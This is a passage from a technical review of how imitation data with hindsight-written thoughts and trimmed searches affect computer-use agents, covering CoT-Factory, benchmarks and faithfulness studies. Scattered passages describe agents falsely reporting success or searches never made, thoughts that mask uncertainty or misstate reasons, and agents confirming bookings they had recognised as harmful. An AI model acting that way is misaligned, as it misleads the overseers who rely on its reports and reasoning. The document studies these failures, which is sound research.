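A student can sometimes learn during a run what the expert knew from the start. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks with a hidden context that stays the same throughout a run, such as which of five machines is best. For the student to eventually do as well as an expert who knows the context, its observations have to distinguish one context from another, and its early mistakes have to be reversible. The eight-menu program meets both conditions, since an open menu shows what it contains and the agent can close it again.

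Whether the student acts during training also matters. In "off-policy" methods, such as supervised fine-tuning on an expert's runs, it never does. In "on-policy" methods, the student acts and learns from the situations its actions lead to. Swamy and colleagues prove that on-policy methods can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the two conditions hold. Their guarantee for off-policy methods is much weaker, because errors from the start of a run continue to count.

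In a version of the machine game with noisy feedback, the off-policy student sometimes picked a machine at random and stayed with it, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. It was still playing that machine after 2,000 steps, and the machine was the right one in only one run out of five, the rate expected by chance. Latching depended sharply on the noise in the feedback and on how often the expert made mistakes. An expert who made more mistakes was safer to imitate, because the expert's runs then looked more like those of a student who didn't know the answer. That supports OpenCUA's decision to let its annotators make mistakes, although clicking on a screen is very different from playing a game with five choices.

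A longer memory does not solve the problem by itself. Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that the expert knew. In one task, the student saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Seeing the last five steps should have helped it work out the target, but including them made off-policy imitation worse. The on-policy method's performance did not drop sharply.

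*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar limit in language models. The teacher is given a reference solution and the student is not. Starting from failed attempts by a small model, the teacher recovered a correct answer in 77 percent of cases and the student in 37 percent. When the teacher was given an unrelated reference, its rate fell to 32 percent, so the advantage came from the solution. The paper proves that the best possible student matches the teacher's average over the references the teacher might have had, the same result that Weihs and colleagues reached.

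The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes work in which the same extra information from the demonstrator hurt models trained to reason at length but helped models trained to follow instructions. A student can often work out the answer to a reasoning problem from the question, but it can't work out what is in a closed menu by reasoning alone.

### Three kinds of program

How much harm the information gap does in the eight-menu example depends on how the location of the export command varies from program to program. Suppose first that it is unpredictable: the command is equally likely to be in any of the eight menus, and nothing on the opening screen gives a clue. An agent that opens the menus one by one and never repeats itself needs this many openings on average:

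$$\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + 8}{8} = 4.5$$

The systematic agent always finds the right menu within eight clicks. An agent trained on direct paths sees only single clicks on the right menu. Across many programs, each of the eight menus is right equally often, so this agent learns to click one at random. Its first click is right 1/8 of the time, the same as the systematic agent's. The two agents differ only in what they do after a wrong first click, and the direct paths contain no examples of that.

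One possibility is that the agent treats the screen as if the task were just beginning and guesses afresh each time. Its chance of finding the command within eight tries is then

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^8 = 65.6\%$$

The agent may also treat its own choice as correct and stop, or keep returning to the same menu. In either case, it never does better than its first click.

| Behavior after a wrong menu | Found by the first opening | Within three | Within eight |
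|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a menu it has not tried | 12.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Guesses afresh | 12.5% | 33.0% | 65.6% |
| Stops or repeats itself | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A test that scores only the first click can't distinguish these agents, and a limit of three openings barely separates the best two. The theory also doesn't predict which of them a fine-tuned language model will resemble. The model may search sensibly even if none of its demonstrations show sensible searching, because its earlier training included a lot of text about people looking for things.

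In other programs the location is fixed. If the export command is always under Tools, demonstrations that go straight there teach the agent where to find it. The agent then needs to open only one menu, while a systematic agent without that knowledge needs to open 4.5 on average. It doesn't matter that the demonstrator already knew the location, because the agent can learn it too.

This knowledge is correct only until an update moves the command. After that, the first click is always wrong, and an agent that can only repeat it never succeeds. *Align While Search* (2025) reports similar failures in simulated households. Agents fine-tuned on expert trajectories had to find objects that had been moved, in rooms laid out much as in training. In more than half of the failures, the agents repeated search patterns from training.

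An agent benefits from both knowing where a command usually is and being able to search for it. Suppose the command is under Tools in 90 percent of programs, and in the rest is equally likely to be in any of the other seven menus. An agent that tries Tools first and then works through the others always finds the command, and opens only 1.4 menus on average. An agent that stops after Tools succeeds 90 percent of the time, which could easily be mistaken for good searching on a benchmark of ordinary software.

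In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on expert runs of a padlock game. The padlock has 15 switches and opens when all of them match a secret code. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and five were random. The experts knew the whole code. The model learned the ten fixed positions but could only guess the rest. It still predicted that the lock would open after it had set the last five switches, because the lock had always opened for the experts.

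Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts, with the failures labeled as failures. The error in its expectations fell from 1.39 to 0.18 by one measure, but its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. Training on random attempts without any expert runs gave a success rate of 0.05 percent, so the demonstrations had taught the model something valuable. Training on its own attempts removed most of its false confidence but did not make it noticeably better at finding the remaining five positions.

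In the last kind of program, the location varies but visible cues predict it. For example, programs with a Data menu might keep the export command there, while the others keep it under File. The demonstrator might know each location by heart and ignore the menu names. The learner sees the names, and by averaging over programs that look the same to it, it learns the right rule, which is to click Data if there is one and File otherwise. Here a direct path teaches an inference that carries over to new programs. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that self-delusion matters less when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden information.

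Much commercial software follows conventions, so its menus are probably mostly fixed or predictable. A user's own folders are less predictable. Someone recording a demonstration on their own computer knows which folder contains last year's invoices, but an agent working for somebody else does not.

### A location stated in a thought

Without a written thought, an agent that clicks on the wrong menu has only the click in its history. A retrofitted thought adds a sentence such as "The export command is under Tools." Such sentences are always true in the demonstrations but true only one time in eight when the agent is guessing, which is the prize-or-frog error again, with a statement in place of a box:

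$$P(\text{command in } m \mid \text{thought names } m) = 1, \qquad P(\text{command in } m \mid \text{do}(\text{thought names } m)) = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

The agent reads its own thought before choosing an action, and the thought looks the same as a statement based on something it saw. Ortega and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model does not distinguish words it generated from words that came from elsewhere. Douglas and colleagues give an illustration in which a model has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its next words then depend on a text in which Maxwell is the author, so it may elaborate the mistake. They did not measure how often this happens.

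In the eight-menu program, the agent has written that the export command is under Tools, but the open Tools menu has no such command. The demonstrations contain no such conflict, so they don't teach the agent whether to believe the screen or its earlier thought. It might try another menu, open every item under Tools in search of a hidden submenu, or choose "Save as" and report that the export is done. If the agent had written "I'll try Tools first", it would have made the same click without leaving a false statement in its history.

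How long the agent keeps the statement depends on how its memory works. Qwen-CUA keeps old thoughts after it discards the screenshots, so a wrong claim can stay in memory after the screenshot that disproved it is gone. Xue and colleagues' EvoCUA keeps the screenshots and thoughts from its five most recent steps, and only brief descriptions of earlier actions. By the time it reaches the eighth menu, its first claims are gone, but the list of clicks still shows which menus it has tried.

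*Better than Your Teacher* (2024) provides the most direct evidence that stated reasons matter. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an expert model with access to hidden information about the household corrected an agent's steps, and the agent trained on the corrections. The paper compared five prompts, ranging from one that gave the expert no hidden information to one that encouraged it to use hidden information freely. The agents' success rose up to the middle prompt and then fell sharply, and the expert encouraged to use hidden information freely produced a much worse agent than the expert given none.

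In the examples, both the middle and best-informed experts chose the right action. The middle expert gave a reason the agent could have come up with, while the best-informed expert's reason revealed the hidden information. This suggests that the best-informed expert's reasons caused much of the harm, though the prompts may also have changed the experts' actions at other steps. It also suggests that some hidden information helps a demonstrator who can justify the resulting action from what the agent sees.

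### Removing the search

When an agent works without outside help, its record has no information gap, because each action depended only on what the agent had seen by then. Editing the record can create a gap. Suppose an agent opens the eight menus in random order until it finds the export command, and a pipeline then deletes the clicks on the wrong menus. The edited record shows a single click on the right menu, exactly what a demonstrator who knew the answer would have recorded. If the pipeline does this across many programs, the resulting data shows direct paths where the agent actually searched.

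EvoCUA's training includes a step of this kind. After the initial round of imitation, the agent attempts many tasks, and Xue and colleagues keep its successful runs for further fine-tuning. A judge model reads each run and masks the steps it considers redundant. As with the steps OpenCUA skips, the wrong menus might remain in the history for later steps, but the agent would not be trained to choose them.

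Xue and colleagues have a good reason to trim. They report that agents trained without aggressive filtering become fragile, producing conflicting actions for the same screen or clicking the same spot endlessly. Many redundant steps have nothing to do with searching, such as a second click on a button that was slow to respond, and an agent trained by imitation would repeat them about as often as they occur in the data. Even real searching can be a bad example. If the export command is always under Tools, untrimmed runs would teach the agent to open an average of 3.5 useless menus before the right one.

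Like OpenCUA's reflector, the judge has the benefit of hindsight. Opening File for the first time was informative, even though the command turned out to be elsewhere, but opening it again after finding nothing there was wasteful even without hindsight. A judge asked to remove redundant steps may well remove both.

Xue and colleagues did not compare trimmed runs with untrimmed ones, so their experiments don't show what trimming contributed. The stage that includes trimming, fine-tuning on successful runs, added 3.1 points to one model's success rate and 3.7 points to another's. In the initial training data, they also add checks that a strict trimmer would remove, such as having the agent look at a file's status before finishing to confirm that its work succeeded.

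For impossible tasks, they trim much more, removing every intermediate action and keeping only the reasoning and the final declaration of failure. This makes sense if the task is visibly impossible, such as cutting a video in a plain text editor. An agent that clicks around for twenty steps before declaring failure wastes time and may damage something.

But if the eight-menu program has no export command, an agent can only find that out by opening the menus. With those steps removed, the demonstration shows an agent that gives up without looking. If the remaining reasoning mentions that the menus had no export command, the learner is trained to report a search it never made.

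Suppose a tenth of the tasks in the training data are impossible and the opening screen doesn't reveal which. By the averaging result, the learner will give up immediately on about a tenth of all tasks, including ones it could have completed. It will start searching in the other nine-tenths of the impossible tasks, but no demonstration shows it how to conclude, after checking eight menus without finding the command, that the command isn't there.

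Xue and colleagues observe that their models learn to declare failure quickly, whereas learning to recognize success requires a carefully chosen share of successful examples. The models could learn to declare failure quickly because impossible tasks are easy to spot, or because they no longer need to search before declaring it.

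## Do reconstructed thoughts train agents as well as original ones?

The thoughts in datasets such as OpenCUA are hard to judge because nobody recorded what the demonstrators were thinking. In *CoT-Factory*, Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with trajectories from a model that had written down its thoughts. They hid the thoughts, had a second model reconstruct them from the actions, and trained the same small model once on the original thoughts and once on the reconstructed ones.

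### Reconstructing hidden thoughts

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,535 command-line tasks in fields such as physics and astronomy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task twice, and filtering left 2,852 runs with an average of 52.8 turns. The model saw only the public instruction and the results of its own commands, so its actions could not draw on hidden information. The runs also contain plenty of exploration, because Zou and colleagues rebuilt tasks whose files already contained what the agent was supposed to find out.

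Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, writes the reconstructed thoughts. To train it, Zhu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the history, think and choose an action at each of 70,724 steps in 1,341 trajectories. The action didn't have to match the recorded one. At one step, the recorded agent wrote a release audit, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose to inspect the commit history first. Given the history and the action DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose, Qwen3.5-4B then learned to produce the thought that had come before that action.

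Every thought in the writer's training data therefore came before its action. A writer that learned perfectly from these examples would match the ideal writer of retrofitted thoughts for the agent DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A writer that only follows a prompt, like OpenCUA's, has no such examples to keep its thoughts close to what an agent would think.

The writer reconstructs each hidden thought from the instruction, the earlier actions and their results, and the recorded action. It isn't given the result of that action, anything later, or the thoughts it has written for earlier steps. Leaving out those earlier thoughts allows it to work on all the steps at once, but it also means that no thought can refer back to a plan from an earlier one.

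Some histories run to more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the writer tends to lose sight of the action it is supposed to explain. Zhu and colleagues therefore have it predict each token both with and without the action, and exaggerate the difference:

$$p_{\text{guided}} \;\propto\; \frac{p(\text{token} \mid g, h, a)^2}{p(\text{token} \mid g, h)}$$

This guidance raised the share of thoughts that passed a quality check on the first attempt from 69.5 to 89.4 percent. It also favors thoughts that point more strongly to the action than an agent's own thoughts would. In the eight-menu example, an ideal writer explains a click with a confident thought 10 percent of the time. If the confident thought begins with the name of the menu, the guidance raises that rate to 47 percent. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether their guided thoughts were overconfident.

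The quality check compares each thought with the history. Qwen3.8-27B first judges whether the thought could reasonably lead to the recorded action. It then lists the problems and plans in the thought, with the reasoning behind each, and looks for unsupported facts, arithmetic errors and expected outcomes presented as observations. Before anyone has opened the Tools menu, "Export is probably under Tools" could pass this check, but "Tools contains the export command" should fail. The writer gets up to eight attempts at each step. If they all fail, the action stays in the data, but the student does not train on a thought for that step.

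The checker's input includes neither the original thought nor any later results, so it can't favor guesses that turn out to be right. But if the recorded agent had access to the location of everything, guesses across the dataset would be right far too often, and the checker would miss this because it examines one thought at a time.

### The students' scores

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with three others developed for questions with known answers. Trace Inversion trains a model to reconstruct the reasoning that commercial models hide (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026, *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*). RLT shows a writer the solution and rewards explanations that raise the probability a student model assigns to that solution (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*). VR also gives the writer the answer, and puts more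 weight on thoughts that lead to it (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*).

The student was Qwen3.5-4B again, and the test was Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Thoughts in the training data | Average success over three attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Student before fine-tuning | 18.35% | 31.46% |
| Original | 28.46% | 40.44% |
| Reconstructed by CoT-Factory | 26.96% | 40.44% |
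| Original, but training only on the actions | 19.48% | 33.71% |
| Reconstructed by Trace Inversion | 13.48% | 24.71% |
| Selected as in VR | 13.10% | 26.96% |
| Reconstructed by RLT | 10.48% | 15.73% |
| None | 3.33% | not reported |

The difference between original and reconstructed thoughts is four successes in 267 attempts at the benchmark's 89 tasks, which could easily be chance. A larger student, with 9 billion parameters, improved from 22.10 to 34.08 percent with the original thoughts and to 30.71 percent with the reconstructed ones, a difference of nine successes.

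The student in the fourth row could read the original thoughts in its history, but it was graded during training only on its actions. It barely improved on this benchmark, and on the older Terminal-Bench 1.0 its average fell from 28.75 to 10.00 percent. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to write the thoughts, which this student had to do at test time without having been trained to.

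Across eight scores from six benchmarks, the 4B student recovered an average of 68 percent of the improvement that the original thoughts gave, though the share varied widely. The student slightly outperformed the one trained on original thoughts on VITA-Cross, which tests tasks that span several services, but recovered only 35 percent of the improvement on DeepPlanning, which tests long plans.

On GAIA, a set of research questions, reconstructed thoughts lowered the 4B student's score from 44.85 to 43.03 percent, while original thoughts raised it to 47.88. Reconstructed thoughts also lowered the 9B student's score. Zhu and colleagues count these drops as zero recovery. Counting them as negative would reduce average recovery from 68 to 61 percent for the 4B student and from 64 to 52 percent for the 9B student.

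Zhu and colleagues found that the students sometimes failed to submit a final answer on GAIA, and attributed this to a bias in the reconstructed data. The original and reconstructed datasets contain the same actions, so the thoughts are the likely cause. Perhaps thoughts written without access to the earlier ones don't teach a model to keep track of a plan or notice when it is complete. That would also fit the weak result on DeepPlanning, but nobody has tested it.

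This experiment varies the source of the thoughts but not how much future knowledge they contain. No version of the writer was given the result of the action, as Kang and colleagues' was, or what someone said a minute later, as Lu and colleagues' was. The recorded agent also had to find things out for itself. The near-tie on Terminal-Bench therefore shows that a writer can supply good thoughts for an agent that had to search, but not for a demonstrator who already knew how to do the task.

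### Checks and variety

Zhu and colleagues tested the parts of their method on 50 of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Increasing the writer's training from 10,000 steps to the full 70,724 raised the student's average from 23.3 to 31.3 percent. Having a model judge each thought as a whole gave 30.6 percent. The model often accepted a thought on one reading and labeled it a hallucination on the next. The structured check gave 37.3 percent, and adding the guidance raised this to 38.0 percent, or one more success in 150 attempts.

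The variety of the thoughts mattered about as much as their accuracy. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. At a temperature of 0, which allows no variety, the student succeeded only 18.7 percent of the time. The writer also produced the same text on every retry, so a third of the steps never got an acceptable thought. At 0.3, nearly every step got one, and the student's success rate was 31.3 percent. At 1.0, the acceptance rate was about the same, but the student's success rate was 38.0 percent.

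This makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the mix of thoughts an agent would have. A writer that always chooses the most likely thought gives similar situations the same explanation, even if agents would approach them in several reasonable ways.

### Action likelihood and false reasoning

A tempting way to judge a reconstructed thought is to measure how likely it makes the recorded action. If the action consists of tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the score is

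$$\ell(a \mid h, z) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(a_j \mid h, z, a_{<j})$$

and lower is better. Zhu and colleagues show cases in which a thought with false arithmetic or a wrong account of the current state scored better than the original.

The eight-menu program shows why this happens. Suppose the recorded action is a click on Tools and no menu has been opened yet. The honest thought "I'll try one of the menus" gives the click a probability of only 1/8, for a score of about 2.1. The score drops to near 0 if the thought is "I can see the export command under Tools", which is false but makes the click almost certain. Because the method selects the thought with the lower score, it systematically selects thoughts that hide the agent's uncertainty when the agent is really uncertain.

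The score is also sensitive to wording. If rephrasing a thought changes the log-probability of each token in a 500-token command by 0.01, the total can change by 5, which changes the command's likelihood by a factor of about 150.

The inventors of two of the rival methods had foreseen part of this problem. Cetin and colleagues point out that an explanation could raise the likelihood of a solution just by repeating it. Their reward therefore has a second term, which penalizes words that the student would find surprising without the solution. VR has a similar safeguard. In simplified form, Zhou and colleagues weight a thought by

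$$\frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x, y)} \times P(\text{correct answer} \mid x, z)$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer shown to the writer. The fraction is small for a thought that comes naturally to someone who knows the answer but not to someone who doesn't.

Zhu and colleagues used VR only to select thoughts by action likelihood, and they describe the reward for their RLT writer as based on action likelihood too. As that writer trained, its reward rose, but its thoughts became less varied and it followed instructions less well. The low scores are therefore good evidence against relying on action likelihood, but weaker evidence against the full VR and RLT methods.

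All three methods had worked well on mathematics. With Trace Inversion, for example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 52.4 percent on a set of math problems, compared with 16.4 percent after training on answers and summaries alone. Zhang and colleagues note that the reconstructed reasoning typically omits the dead ends of the original and sometimes trains students better for that reason. Omitting them is less of a problem in a proof, where the conclusion follows from the premises anyway, than for an agent looking for a file, where a dead end is often the reason for the next step.

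### Instructions to hide the answer

Many pipelines tell the model that writes the reasoning not to reveal what it has been shown. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this instruction on answers to chat requests. They measured how much each word of the reasoning depended on the answer by comparing a model's certainty about the next word with and without the answer in its input.

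Telling the writer to conceal the answer slightly reduced the number of words its text shared with the answer, but raised this measure of dependence from 47.5 to 52.5 on a scaled index. Peng and colleagues suggest that a writer has to keep the answer in mind to avoid it. Having the writer first outline the kinds of steps, without their content, lowered the index to 33.3. The writer used by He and colleagues had a similar instruction to avoid hindsight, so the absence of telltale phrases in its thoughts is only weak evidence that they don't depend on hindsight.

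The effect on students is less clear. Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 33.3 percent after training on reasoning written with the answer in view. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to a confident style that doesn't explore alternatives. But the training data had little comparable mathematics, and this test included no student trained on reasoning written without the answer. The best outline-based method restored the score only to 44.2 percent. On chat requests, students scored 45.2 after training on ordinary forward reasoning and 44.0 after training on answer-first reasoning, a small difference like the one on Terminal-Bench.

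### Does the thought steer the action?

Success rates don't show whether an agent uses its thoughts. For a thought to explain an action, the evidence has to lead to the thought, and the thought has to lead to the action. Retrofitted data probably strengthen the link from thought to action, since the writer fits every thought to the action that follows. They are more likely to weaken the link from evidence to thought, because the writer starts from the action instead of the evidence.

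In experiments, changing an agent's thought has a large effect on its action. *ReflAct* (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and replaced the agent's thought at one step with other thoughts or with nothing. Without a thought, the agent spread its probability over several actions. When it had one, it relied mostly on that thought, even if it was misleading, and less on the rest of its history. Over 134 tasks, the entropy of its choices, which measures how undecided it was, averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them.

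In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more drastic change by giving an agent the reasoning it had written for a different situation, then making it choose an action at once. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key and reach a goal on a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that belonged to the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the one it had chosen in the actual situation.

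Okcu and colleagues found that adding a single sentence often changed an agent's choice. When they added a statement that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched every time if its preference had been below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time if its preference had been at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

But much of the reasoning came after the choice. The agent's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the agent announced a decision, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. So even an agent that thinks before it acts may write much of its explanation in hindsight. These results come from one model on a simple grid, and the evidence on a web page can compete with the text in far more ways.

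### Agents that contradict their thoughts

Studies of phone agents find frequent mismatches between thoughts and actions. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model infer the action each thought implied, given the screen and history. They compared that action with the agent's action and with the correct one. In 14 of 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, correct thoughts preceded wrong actions more often than wrong thoughts preceded correct actions. Larger models had smaller gaps between thought and action, but even agents with 72 billion parameters followed a correct thought with the wrong action in more than 10 percent of steps.

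The test may account for part of this gap, because the model that interpreted the thoughts could see the screen and may have worked out the right action when a thought was vague. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) examined 108 mismatches and found that not all were slightly misplaced clicks: 61.1 percent involved the wrong type of action, such as typing instead of tapping, and 37.0 percent involved the wrong target.

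The less common mismatch, a correct action after a wrong thought, is more relevant to retrofitted data. Dong and colleagues found it especially often on a benchmark with long and sometimes inconsistent thoughts. They believe the agents learned during supervised fine-tuning to go straight from the screen to the action, ignoring the thoughts they wrote. If so, an agent trained by imitation can produce a plausible explanation and an action that doesn't depend on it. But Dong and colleagues did not compare agents trained on original thoughts with agents trained on retrofitted ones.

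*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) shows that researchers can overestimate such mismatches. A program that searched the reasoning for the agent's conclusion found contradictions in 26.4 and 22.0 percent of two models' decisions, but it had often mistaken a rejected option for the conclusion. When the models had to state their decision in a marked field, the rates fell to 0.7 and 1.8 percent. These lower rates show that the models usually do what they announce, but not that their reasoning produced the announcement.

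Agents sometimes recognize a good reason to stop but carry on. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on booking tasks where a fact about a person, shown on another screen, made the booking harmful. With reasoning off, the agents did not mention the fact in 98.8 percent of the harmful runs. With reasoning on, they often connected the fact to the booking but confirmed the booking anyway. They also tended to identify the harm if asked about it just before the final click.

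Training can make an agent's thoughts and actions more consistent. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, taught a phone agent to back out or stop when the screen didn't support the task, then rewarded it for correct actions and for actions that matched its thoughts. Its success on screens with hidden or conflicting information rose from 13.88 to 80.21 percent. Several changes contributed to this result, and an agent can also get the consistency reward by choosing an action first and writing a thought to match.

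### Reading thoughts for reasons

For someone supervising an agent, a thought is therefore better evidence of what the agent will do next than of why. "Export is usually under Tools, so I'll open Tools" is a good reason to expect a click on Tools, but weak evidence that the agent knows anything about this program, because it may have learned such sentences from a writer that had been shown the right menu. The silence in *SEAM* also means that a thought that doesn't mention risk is not evidence of safety.

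*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model depended heavily on their written reasoning and often changed their answers after it. But reasoning could influence an answer and still misdescribe how the model had reached it. So when Okcu and colleagues edited a thought and watched the action change, they tested whether the thought influenced the action, but not whether it accurately described how the model chose that action.

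The amount of training may also matter. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) tracked models learning from worked solutions and found a period when they gave correct answers with contradictory reasoning. The contradictions faded with further training, so a short round of fine-tuning could end before they do. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, report that training can discourage a model from skipping straight to the answer and make it rely on the written reasoning.

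None of these experiments shows that retrofitted thoughts make an agent's own thoughts less faithful. Zhu and colleagues measured success rates. Peng and colleagues measured how much the training text depended on the answer, but not how much the students' own writing did. The studies of phone agents did not vary where the training thoughts came from. The two students in *CoT-Factory* would suit a direct test because they learned from the same actions with different thoughts. Researchers could change the evidence on the screen and the text of the thought separately, then see whether each student follows the evidence or the thought.

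## Do agents trained on such data search when the target is not where they expect?

A high score on familiar software is weak evidence that an agent can search. The difference shows when the first guess fails or the screen is unfamiliar. In the eight-menu program, it might look like this:

| Situation | An agent that searches | An agent that only seems to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tools is open and has no export command | Leaves it and opens another menu | Clicks something else under Tools, or reports success |
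| Three menus have turned out to be wrong | Opens one of the other five | Goes back to one of the three |
| An update has moved the menus | Takes longer but still succeeds | Clicks where the right menu used to be |
| An unrelated window is open at the start | Deals with the window first | Carries out its usual steps regardless |
| Nothing on the screen indicates the location | Treats its first choice as a guess | States the location as a fact |

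Each sign can mislead when taken alone. An agent may cope with a new layout by reading the labels instead of searching. It may return to a menu because its memory no longer holds the screenshot showing that the target wasn't there. And even when an agent clearly fails to search, its training data may not be the reason. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to train the same model on the same tasks twice, once with the wrong turns left in and once with direct paths, and then test both versions on targets in unexpected places. The closest existing experiment used number puzzles.

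### Number puzzles with and without the wrong turns

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used a game called Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 5 and 8 and the target 41, one solution is 8 × 5 = 40, 40 + 3 = 43, 43 − 2 = 41. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, so there are 24 possible first moves. The second move has 12 possibilities and the third has 4:

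$$24 \times 12 \times 4 = 1{,}152$$

The researchers made two datasets from the same 500,000 puzzles. For the first, they ran 12 simple search methods and recorded everything each one tried, including dead ends. Only about 57 percent of these records reached a solution. The second contained only the best solution to each puzzle. They then trained a language model with 250 million parameters from scratch on each dataset, for the same number of steps.

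On new sets of numbers, the model trained on search records solved 51.27 percent of the puzzles, and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73 percent. The search model did better even though its training data contained 285,000 correct solutions and the other model's contained 500,000. The positions it visited overlapped only partly with those of any one of the 12 methods, so it was not simply copying one of them. After further training on its own attempts, it solved 36 percent of the previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the 12 methods had solved.

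The search model had a large advantage in the comparison because its answer counted as correct if a solution appeared anywhere in its record. It could therefore try many combinations on each puzzle, while the other model had one try.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis et al., 2025) removed this advantage by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation. One model was trained on search records, and the other on those records with the wrong turns deleted, which is also how a pipeline turns an agent's search into a direct path. The second model could answer each puzzle many times, and the puzzle counted as solved if any answer was right. This model now beat the search model on Countdown, but lost to it on hard Sudoku boards with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

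Qin and colleagues found that the Countdown search model had copied the weaknesses of the method that produced its data. Training a larger model on the same records did not help, although it did with solutions. The records also made the model write out steps it could have worked out silently. When the researchers left one step out of each record, the search model roughly caught up with the model trained on solutions. In Sudoku, the recorded method solved nearly every board, so it was worth copying, and the solutions took far more steps than in Countdown.

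In Countdown and Sudoku, everything needed for the solution is visible from the start, but a web agent can't see what a closed menu contains until it opens it. The model trained on solutions also started afresh on each attempt, and a checker picked out the correct answer. A web agent often can't reset the site, and it has to notice for itself that an attempt has failed. These differences make search records more valuable to a web agent than they were in Countdown, though an agent trained on clumsy searches may well learn to search that way.

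Another Countdown method keeps the search but uses knowledge of the answer to shorten it. In *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), the model receives the first part of an optimal solution as a hint and searches from there. The successful searches then become training data.

### Unusual starting screens

No study of web or computer-use agents has isolated the effect of hindsight writing on search. Several benchmarks test whether agents search, but they compare finished agents that differ in size, training and the programs around them.

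One such benchmark changes the starting screen. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGUI*, took 111 tasks in ten Windows and web applications and created 500 variants by carrying out some actions before the agent began. In some variants, part of the task was already done. In others, an unrelated menu, tab or setting was open. The goal stayed the same. Combining the results for all the applications gives these success rates:

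| Agent | Usual start | Altered start | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4% | 9.8% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use | 39.6% | 20.0% | 50% |
| WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% | 61% |
| Agent S2 with Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.0% | 31.8% | 71% |
| People | 91.9% | 83.8% | 91% |

The success rate of UI-TARS-1.5, an open model trained specifically to operate interfaces, fell by more than half. Zhao and colleagues conclude that specialized models are good at locating buttons but weak at planning, and that their training does not carry over to varied starting points.

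Part of the difference arises simply because extra steps reduce an unreliable agent's success rate by a larger proportion. If an agent's steps succeed independently and a typical task has six of them, a success rate of 23.4 percent implies that each step works 78.5 percent of the time. Two more steps would leave this agent with 62 percent of its original success rate, while the GPT-5.1 agent would keep 88 percent of its own. Both agents did worse than these estimates, so the altered screens probably caused some confusion as well, but the table does not rank the agents by search ability.

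The agents also had a description of the usual route, because the benchmark supplies subtitles from a tutorial video. If the tutorial begins by opening a menu and the menu is already open, an agent that follows it will close the menu. One would expect the same error from a model trained on direct paths, so the error may come from the tutorial rather than from training. The GPT-5.1 agent did best when the task was already partly completed, succeeding 52.1 percent of the time. When the change required additional steps, it succeeded 34.1 percent of the time.

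### Targets that are out of sight

A target may be on the right page but below the edge of the screen. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chart the Invisible*, collected 218 interactions from 55 Android apps and asked seven models for the next action. When the target was visible, the models chose correctly 90.1 percent of the time on average. When they had to swipe to reveal it, the figure was 42.9 percent. In 83.73 percent of the failures, the model clicked on the wrong visible element.

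This looks much like the confident click on the wrong menu, but general models did it too. Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 got 47 and 49 percent of the swipes right, and the five models specialized for interfaces got between 35 and 44 percent. Specialized training may therefore make the habit somewhat worse, but it can't be the only cause. The test also stopped after one action, so it couldn't show whether a model would have recognized its mistake on the next screen. On complete tasks that required exploration, Hu and colleagues found that marking the scrollable areas on the screenshot raised the average success rate of nine agents from 64.8 to 82.7 percent, so many of the agents could evidently explore once they knew where they could scroll.

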